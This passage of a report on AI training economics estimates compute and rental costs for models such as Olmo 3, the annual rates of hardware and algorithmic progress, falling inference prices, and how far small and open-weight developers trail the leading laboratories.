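Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, provides a check on these costs because its developers publish how the time was spent. The largest model has 32 billion parameters, all used for every token. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 56 days passed between the start of its training and the evaluation of its reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At an assumed $2 an hour per H100, that is $2.75 million. In the developers' own tests, the model was the best of its size whose data and training code are also public.

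Pretraining Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Like Trinity Large, it is close to the 10^24 FLOP example used throughout this report. At 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, the formula gives about $1.5 million, a little over half of the reported cost. Part of the difference comes from lower utilization, which works out at about 30% in pretraining. Another part comes from the nine days after pretraining, when the developers trained the model to follow instructions and reason. An unstable cluster stretched one 18-hour stage over several days, and the reinforcement learning lost at least one day out of five. The reported cost covers the 56-day run but not earlier research or salaries.

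Academic projects have the same overheads on a smaller scale. *LinMix* (2026) studies how to choose the mix of sources in a model's training data. It trained about 7,000 tiny models, with 30 million to 100 million parameters, and then tested its conclusions on models with 1 billion and 4 billion. The tiny models took about 6,600 GPU-hours in total, while ten runs of the 4-billion-parameter model took 17,000. The experiments in the paper used 34,000 GPU-hours, but preliminary work and failed jobs raised the project's total by half, to about 51,000, which is $120,000 at $2.35 an hour.

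### Starting from someone else's model

A developer who starts from an open-weight model avoids most of these costs, because whoever released it has already paid for the data, the experiments and the failed attempts. The model is also a full-sized prototype, so the developer can test what it does before renting any hardware, instead of forecasting from small runs.

Training after pretraining usually costs much less. After first releasing Olmo 3, its developers ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and produced a better reasoning model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that cost about $226,000, or 8% of the cost of the original 56 days. Arcee fine-tuned Trinity Large on 230 billion tokens, 1.4% of the number used in pretraining. Arcee had previously adapted other companies' models on 64 H100s, which would cost about $110,000 a month to rent at March 2026 prices.

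DeepSeek showed that the method works for reasoning too. Its reasoning model R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3, helped produce 800,000 training examples, which DeepSeek used to turn smaller ordinary models into reasoning models. DeepSeek gave no figure for computing in its paper on R1, but Patel and colleagues believe that generating R1's training data and doing the reinforcement learning took a lot of it.

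Reinforcement learning can also run on hardware that would be unsuitable for pretraining, because chips spend much of the time generating attempts at problems and can do this without constantly exchanging results. Prime Intellect, the company that managed Arcee's clusters, took advantage of this to train a reasoning model on computers spread around the world (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025). *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes software that lets some chips keep generating answers while others update the model. A developer could therefore rent several small groups of GPUs rather than wait for one large cluster.

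Later training can improve a weak base model only to a limited extent. Arcee gave up its old business partly because further training brought shrinking gains on some demanding tasks, where the remaining errors occurred because the base model lacked the necessary abilities. Some customers also wanted to know what data the model had been trained on, which Arcee couldn't tell them when another company had made the base model. A developer who relies on open-weight models also needs other companies to keep releasing good ones.

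### A $3 billion run on a $40 billion machine

A training run uses only a small part of a machine's life. If a machine costs K, lasts L years and always has a tenant, then using it for t years is worth about

rental value = K × t / L

before interest, electricity and profit. For Arcee, the difference between renting and buying was decisive. At roughly $59,000 per GPU, the cost implied by December 2026 figures for the B200, its 2,048 chips would have cost about $120 million to buy. That is twenty times the estimated rent for 33 days and more than twice all the money the company had raised.

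The largest machines also cost far more to build than to use for one run, but the lower figure can be misleading. A 2025 forum estimate put the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $40 billion to $45 billion, including about $27 billion for chips and networking and $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling. It valued a run of three to four months on the site's 400,000 chips at about $3 billion. The formula gives a similar figure if the equipment lasts four years: $42.5 billion × 3.5 months / 48 months is $3.1 billion.

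A developer with $3 billion could not have ordered that run, because someone first had to raise the other $40 billion. The $3.1 billion is enough only if other tenants pay for the remaining 44.5 months. If the site had only one tenant, for three and a half months a year, that tenant would have to pay $10.6 billion for each run. Few companies want 400,000 linked chips, so neither the owner nor its bank can count on finding the next tenant.

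A short rental of a machine this size is therefore possible only after someone has committed to the whole machine, either an owner who built it for its own use or a main tenant with spare time on it. SpaceX, which leases to Anthropic and Google, is an example of such an owner. If no such machine exists, even a well-funded project has to wait for one to be built. According to the same forum discussion, that takes about nine months for the buildings, power and cooling, plus two or three months to install the chips.

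Smaller clusters avoid most of this difficulty. Many companies can use 2,000 GPUs, so a provider can buy that many without knowing who will rent them next year. Seed-then-rent is therefore much more realistic at 10^24 FLOP than at the frontier.

### Does AI still need giant machines?

If good models no longer require the largest machines, small developers lose little by being unable to rent them. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, makes this case from the experience of supporting a very large training run at Microsoft. The argument has three parts:

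- Microsoft built an enormous machine for the successor to GPT-4, and the resulting model disappointed. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and withdrew it that July. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, which suggests that each copy needed about 120 GPUs.
- OpenAI's first reasoning model was a success, although OpenAI had probably trained it on an older and smaller machine.
- Data on a couple of dozen production runs suggest that developers now prefer to train moderately large models for hours or days on moderately large clusters.

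Lockwood thinks companies are still building giant machines mostly because they committed to them years ago. Microsoft bought the land for one in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out.

The evidence for the first part is good, and GPT-5's smaller final run also supports it. The second part is weaker, since Lockwood infers the size of the machine from release dates and from what Microsoft and OpenAI didn't announce. Lockwood also describes the talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion, and doesn't explain how the couple of dozen runs were selected. Epoch AI, though, thought OpenAI had used less computing for GPT-5 because it had not yet learned to scale up the later stages of training, and expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

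Even if Lockwood is right about single runs, developers may need just as many chips. OpenAI's research spending rose while its final run shrank, as one would expect if most of the money goes on experiments. Several medium-sized clusters can do those experiments as well as one giant machine, and they are easier to build and rent. They aren't cheaper per operation, though, so the shift towards experiments mainly helps a small developer find hardware rather than pay for it.

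Lockwood accepts that a giant machine is still useful because it finishes a run sooner, so the developer learns much earlier if the run is going to fail. Finishing in a tenth of the time requires splitting each training step among at least ten times as many chips. To keep them all busy, the developer usually has to process more text per step, and beyond some point the extra text improves the model little. Arcee met this limit on a small scale. It doubled the text per step when it moved Trinity Nano from 256 GPUs to 512, and it chose a training method that tolerates larger steps.

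## How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance fall?

A developer who only wants to match an existing model benefits from waiting, because each dollar buys more operations and better methods need fewer operations to get the same result. In direct comparisons, better methods alone have reduced the operations needed by a factor of about two each year. Statistical estimates for language models are higher, at a factor of about three to six each year.

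### Two gains that multiply

If price-performance multiplies by g each year and algorithmic progress divides the operations needed by a, then

cost after t years = cost today / (g × a)^t

The table applies this to a final training run that costs $100 million today.

| Yearly gain from hardware (g) | Yearly gain from methods (a) | Cost of the same result after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | none | $13.6 million |
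| none | 2.8 | $581,000 |
| 1.4 | 2.8 | $108,000 |
| 1.49 | 6 | $1,750 |

The last two results differ 62-fold, although both use published rates. Most of the gap comes from methods, which contribute a factor of 172 in one case and 7,776 in the other. The rate of improvement in methods is about twice as high in the second case, but over five years it compounds to a gain 45 times as large. Hardware adds little to the gap, with factors of 5.4 and 7.3.

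Neither result is a forecast. At the March 2026 rent and 40% utilization, $100 million pays for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, matching that run's performance would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, a fortieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Nobody has shown that better methods can shrink a run that far, and some of the best ones help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is four times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20.

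The hardware rates are uncertain too. The rent for an H100 rose by more than 70% between October 2025 and late November 2026. The formula also leaves out the cost of experiments and salaries. It assumes that the developer knows the better methods, many of which the leading laboratories keep secret.

Even so, algorithmic progress makes waiting far more practical. A project with $2 million that wanted the result of a 10^26 FLOP run, which costs $163 million, would have to wait 11 to 13 years if it relied only on cheaper hardware. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 2.8, the wait would be 3.2 years. If only methods improved, it would be 4.3 years.

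Fewer jobs are then worth starting right away. With only the hardware gain of 1.4 times a year, delaying a job on a fixed budget gets it done sooner only if the job would take more than about 36 months if started now. With both gains, the threshold drops to just under nine months.

### Image recognition

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new designs to the same standard and compare how many operations each needs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. The paper's version of AlexNet included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 a newer network, EfficientNet, could reach that accuracy with a 44th of the operations,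 because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

A 44-fold gain in seven years is a factor of 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown estimate that Moore's law made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period, so the two gains multiply to about 480-fold.

Even in this simple case, the result depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. Stopping there would have made the measured gain 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful difference in their final accuracy.

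Falling dollar costs reflect several kinds of progress. DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, asked entrants to train an image classifier to about 93% accuracy on ImageNet, again allowing five guesses per image. The original entry cost $2,323, and a later one cost $12.60, a 184-fold reduction. Hernandez and Brown date the cheaper entry to September 2017, less than a year after the competition was announced, but they almost certainly meant 2018, since the competition only began in late 2017.

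By their count, better methods had cut the operations needed for that accuracy only about tenfold. The remaining factor of 18 would then have come from faster chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilization. A first entry also leaves a lot of room for easy improvements, so a 184-fold fall is unlikely to repeat every year.

### What it costs to train GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that training it cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 machines running for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy's open-source project nanochat trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, which combines results from 22 language tests. The run took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $73 at $3 per GPU-hour.

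Rental prices give a rough way to divide this fall between hardware and methods. Google charged $8 an hour for a board of four TPU v3 chips with a combined peak of 492 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. That is about 62 teraFLOP/s for each dollar of hourly rent, compared with 330 for an H100 at $3 an hour.

| Source of the fall | Factor over seven years | Factor each year |
|---|---|---|
| More peak speed for each dollar of rent | 5.4 | 1.3 |
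| Everything else | 110 | 2.0 |
| Total | 589 | 2.5 |

"Everything else" includes utilization as well as better methods. If OpenAI's run achieved half the utilization of Karpathy's, methods account for a factor of 55, or 1.8 a year. Those methods include better training data. Nanochat learned from web pages that other developers had filtered with the help of a much larger language model. The $73 excludes the cost of that filtering and of the many earlier runs in which Karpathy and others found the right settings.

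If costs fell 2.5-fold a year, as they did for GPT-2, a $100 million run would cost about $1 million after five years. That is nearly ten times what it would cost with yearly gains of 1.4 and 2.8 multiplied together. GPT-2 may understate how fast costs fall for larger models, because a small model gains less from methods that work best at scale. The comparison is still valuable because it relies on public methods and real prices, and anyone with $73 can repeat the cheaper run.

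### Estimates for larger language models

Retraining large models with old methods would be too expensive, so researchers infer the rate of algorithmic progress from published results. The figure of 2.8 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well models predicted two standard collections of text. The computing needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

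This is a historical average, and most of the models it covers are far smaller than those of 2026. The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from that of the larger budgets that came with them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid that problem and arrived at a gain of about six a year. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

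score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This puts models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The second step relates capability to training:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of using more of them, and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models trained with the same recipe, b stays the same, so comparing its larger and smaller members gives k. The researchers had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the gain from better methods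 was

a = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The exponent makes the answer very sensitive to k. The first Llama family implies a fivefold gain a year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year. At 50 a year, with hardware also improving by 49% a year, the $100 million run would cost four cents after five years, which shows that such an extrapolation means little.

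The estimate also attributes some progress to better methods when it had other causes. Models that reason at length do better on benchmarks partly because they use more computing for each answer, but F counts only training. Every model that advanced the frontier in the year after September 2024 was a reasoning model. The researchers left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the larger model's training doesn't appear in F. But developers also use other models to write training text, and outsiders can't always tell how much of the text was written this way.

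Finally, the calculation assumes that methods improve at the same rate for runs of every size. Ho and colleagues say that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but that they don't have enough data to check. Sixfold a year is therefore best read as an estimate for models near the frontier, and a developer reproducing a model like GPT-2 should expect a lower rate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

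In late 2026 two leading laboratories released data that they had kept secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

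The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion. Another participant points out that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest could have used more computing. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Other developers may therefore need more computing to get the same result.

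McCandlish also said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses. If their estimates are too high mainly for recent models, the sixfold rate is too low, because the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to larger runs. For example, if the estimates were accurate at the start of a three-year period and four times too high at the end, correcting them would raise the yearly gain from a factor of 6 to about 9.5.

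Kaplan's statement gives no yearly rate, and "dominated" is stronger than Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which attributes just over half of the progress to better methods. On their scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods contributed about 0.30 of that.

The disclosures also help explain why one study found a gain of 2.8 and the other 6. The lower figure is based on how well a model predicts text, which leaves out most of what it learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach as Ho and colleagues' scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. A measure based only on loss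 would have shown almost no progress in either case.

Progress also comes at an uneven pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published losses for 13 models, measured on some of the company's own code. They found that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that scores on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

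The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research to a series of larger runs. That would make loss drop suddenly even if researchers were not finding better methods any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI measured the losses on a small amount of data, and that how a model divides text into tokens affects its score. Mowshowitz still reads the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

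Developers need computing power to make algorithmic progress. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

### The price of running a model

The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster than most estimates for the cost of training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software problems). They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell, excluding models that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

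| Test | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open-weight models | Open-weight models, after adjusting for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software | 4.7-fold | – | – |

The software result is based on 13 prices, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it is compatible with no fall.

These rates are much lower than an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, in which token prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the whole test rather than the price per token. A reasoning model can cost less per token than an older model but more per answer, because it generates many more tokens.

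To isolate the effect of better methods, they used open-weight models and divided the results by about 1.43, the yearly gain from hardware if the cost of a given speed falls 30% a year. But according to the title of the study they cite, performance per dollar improved by about 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the two open-weight results to 3.5 and 3.6. Either way, better methods made running a model somewhat more than three times cheaper each year.

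Open-weight models are used because any cloud company can run one, so rivals can undercut a provider that charges much more than its costs. The owner of a closed model can charge a large markup at first and cut it when a rival appears, which lowers the price without any technical progress. In mathematics, the factor by which the price fell each year was 2.5 times larger across all models than across open-weight ones, while in science questions it was only 1.2 times larger. Changing markups probably explain part of these differences.

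Subsidies have a similar effect. A provider may sell below cost to attract customers, and its prices then fall faster than its costs until it runs out of money or decides to stop. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a price of zero, which were probably promotions, but outsiders cannot identify every price that is below cost. Cheaper hardware cannot explain why Anthropic's token prices fell by almost half in late 2026, since the rent on a B200 rose over the same months.

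The threefold gain also describes the models with the lowest price for their performance. Across all open-weight models with available data, the price of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. Prices fell fastest for high scores, at 31-fold a year for the best group of models on the science test, compared with 1.7-fold for the weakest. A developer who needs only modest performance has probably already had most of the savings.

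### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

A lower price per token may not lower the bill if each task takes more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, so the total cost rises tenfold. The cost of running the best available model on the three tests followed roughly this pattern, rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year even as each earlier level of performance became cheaper.

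Some of the apparent technical progress therefore comes from higher spending. On the science questions, the best-value models improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Spending mattered less in mathematics, where a model that cost $0.10 to test could match the results that a model costing $1 to test had achieved about three months earlier.

Longer answers also raise the cost of training, because in reinforcement learning the developer pays for every token of every attempt. A developer who copies an older reasoning model can benefit from cheaper tokens, since the copy needs no more of them than the original did. Training a better model usually requires letting it think for longer, and the extra tokens can use up the savings.

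## Does cheaper computing let small developers keep up with the largest ones?

Cheaper computing helps small developers reach what the largest ones could do a few years earlier. It helps the largest developers just as much, so it does not close the gap by itself. In theory, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up on any test with a maximum score, but never does on most measures that have no maximum. In practice, the best models that anyone can download have stayed roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, although the companies that make these downloadable models are themselves large.

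### More developers get in, and the leaders move on

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper hardware and better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

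Suppose that a new ability takes a $1 billion training run today, and that the cost falls 3.92-fold a year (1.4-fold from hardware times 2.8-fold from methods). A developer who spends $100 million on each model can afford the ability after 1.7 years. One who spends $1 million has to wait 5.1 years, and one who spends $1,000 has to wait about ten. When the $1 million developer can afford it, the $100 million developer is still training models with a hundred times as much computing, and has probably found other abilities by then.

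If an ability appears only above some level of performance, the developer with the biggest budget usually reaches that level first and is the only one with the ability for a while. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed new skills in mathematics and coding.

A technical lead loses its value when performance on a task has almost no room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost no accuracy and other developers can catch up. In direct competition, though, even a small lead can be valuable. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case. Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building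 a model into software that people already use.

The basic argument assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions make small developers' position look better than it is, because the largest companies have raised their spending faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their methods secret.

### A $1,000 budget against one that keeps growing

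In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues let the leader's budget grow and still reach a hopeful conclusion for small developers. In their model, one developer spends $1,000 on every training run, while the other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Computing used to train deep learning models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing that by the 1.4-fold gain from hardware gives 3.57. Both developers get the same gains from hardware and methods.

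Under a scaling law, the loss above the floor is A × C^(−a), where C is the computing used. The floor is the same for both developers and cancels out, which leaves

gap(t) = A × C0^(−a) × [(g_h × g_a)^(−a × t) − (g_h × g_a × g_i)^(−a × t)]

C0 is the computing that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP. The yearly gains are g_h = 1.4 from hardware, g_a = 2.8 from methods and g_i = 3.57 from the leader's extra spending, and the exponent a is 0.155. The gap is zero at the start and approaches zero again in the distant future, so it must peak somewhere in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

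g_i^(a × t) = ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)

and taking logarithms gives the time of the peak:

t = [1 / (a × ln g_i)] × ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)]

With these values, t is about 3.3 years. It does not depend on A or C0, so the peak would come at the same time if both developers had started with $1 million.

| Year | Leader's spending on a model | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
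|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader halves its loss above the floor every 1.7 years, and the small developer every 3.3. The leader's faster halving widens the gap at first, but halving 0.02 removes much less than halving 0.2. After the gap peaks, the small developer improves by more each year than the leader, because the leader has so little loss left to remove. By year 15, the leader would be spending about $200 billion on each model for a loss 0.03 lower than the small developer's.

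The date of the peak barely depends on how fast the leader's spending grows. If it grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the final runs of the largest models, the gap peaks at 0.15 after 3.6 years. The date depends more on the scaling law's exponent, and with an older law whose exponent is 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

However, under the same equations, the small developer falls further behind when the gap is measured in time. After t years, its model is as good as the leader's was after 0.52t years, so it falls behind by nearly half a year every year and is almost five years behind in year ten. The gap in loss closes only because the leader's extra years eventually reduce loss by so little.

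Someone who only runs models catches up faster than someone who trains them. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget can run a model ten times larger, which would normally take about a hundred times as much computing to train. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model available, which closes the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues' data fit this better than they fit the prediction about training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were furthest behind the best model in 2023 and 2024, then gained on it quickly. The researchers had no good data on training budgets, so they compared models by number of parameters. By this measure, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, and they call the evidence inconclusive. A growing gap would not yet refute their prediction, because their formula predicts that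 the gap will peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters.

They also doubt that the argument covers newer training methods. It is about models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what the model learns from, and may have no similar limit.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, a group that included all three of the original researchers, revised the conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They show that whether the gap closes depends on how performance is measured. They prove that it closes on every measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit.

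On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of the computing used. (The proof requires the measure to grow fairly smoothly.) Suppose that the leader's effective computing multiplies by b each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor c. After t years,

ln C = t × ln b + ln C0 for the leader, and t × ln c + ln C0 for the small developer

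The difference in ln C between the large and small developers keeps growing, so the small developer falls further behind every year on a measure that rises in step with ln C. The difference in ln(ln C) settles at a constant, ln(ln b / ln c), so a measure that rises in step with ln(ln C) is the borderline case, where the gap neither closes nor keeps growing.

The quantity ln ln C grows very slowly with computing power. A millionfold increase in C, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises it only from 3.83 to 4.09.

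Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, as long as the success rate stays acceptable. If a task succeeds only when every step does, and each step fails with probability e, then the longest task with success rate q has

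n = ln q / ln(1 − e)

steps. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises success on the ten-step task to 99%. The engineer who checks every few hours gains nine percentage points, and can never gain more than one more. The engineer who wants long tasks can now hand over 693 steps, and another tenfold cut would allow almost 7,000.

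The paper's appendix applies this to data from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by how long their tasks would take a person. It compares the leaders with a developer who never spends more on a model than GPT-4 cost. Its formulas give these results for the longest tasks that each can complete half the time, and for success on tasks that take a person four hours:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's task length | Fixed budget's task length | Leader's success at four hours | Fixed budget's success at four hours |
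|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 71% | 28% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

Fogelson and colleagues call these stylized estimates rather than forecasts, and the 150,000-hour figure is not reliable. But both halves of the table come from the same trend. By 2035, the difference between the two developers would hardly matter to someone who only needs four-hour tasks done, but it would be the main concern for someone who needs the longest possible tasks done.

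Both kinds of measure apply to chess. Programs still get stronger with more computing, but any cheap phone can beat the world champion, so small machines caught up long ago if the goal is to beat people. Contests between developers don't fit either category. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a developer with a tiny lead wins the whole contract, even on a test where the scores have nearly converged.

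The theorem is also about the very long run. A gap can grow for years before it closes, and in the table the gap takes twelve years to nearly disappear, even on four-hour tasks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the best available evidence of how well followers are keeping up, though they are an imperfect measure. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when it could have matched the best model of any kind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap between the two dates averaged four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

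The four-month lag is based on a generous rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones.

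The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on computer security tasks as closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

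Forecasts that the gap is about to close have done badly. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models' lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

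Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar trend in task length, the measure on which the theory predicts a lasting gap. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of task they could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed models in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and this extrapolation deserves as much caution as Dborin's.

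All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they understate the gap to the best existing model. By early December 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the newest, from November, scored well above the company's best public model.

A steady lag of a few months is also much shorter than the theory predicts for a developer on a fixed budget. At the rates Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer still spending what GPT-4 cost would have been about 20 months behind by December 2026. Open-weight developers have done better mainly by spending more and learning from the leaders.

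### What it costs to stay close

The final training runs of these models are affordable. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At 40% utilization and the March 2026 rent, that would cost about $16 million. But final runs are a small part of the total cost, and Z.ai and MiniMax each spent well over $100 million on research computing in a single year. The models are also getting very large. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). At 16 bits each, they would fill the memory of 70 H100s.

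The largest developers spend far more on computing than small ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The amount of computing used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, growing more than 50% a year.

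*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways in which developers with a tenth of the computing might make up for it:

- They could invent better methods faster. This seems unlikely, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.
- They could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But a new training run takes perhaps three months more, and the leaders can copy too.
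- They could train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, when about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability.

Only the last of these, training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing but not a tenfold one. It also works less well for small models. On the AIME mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Leaders can also prevent this kind of training by keeping their best models to themselves.

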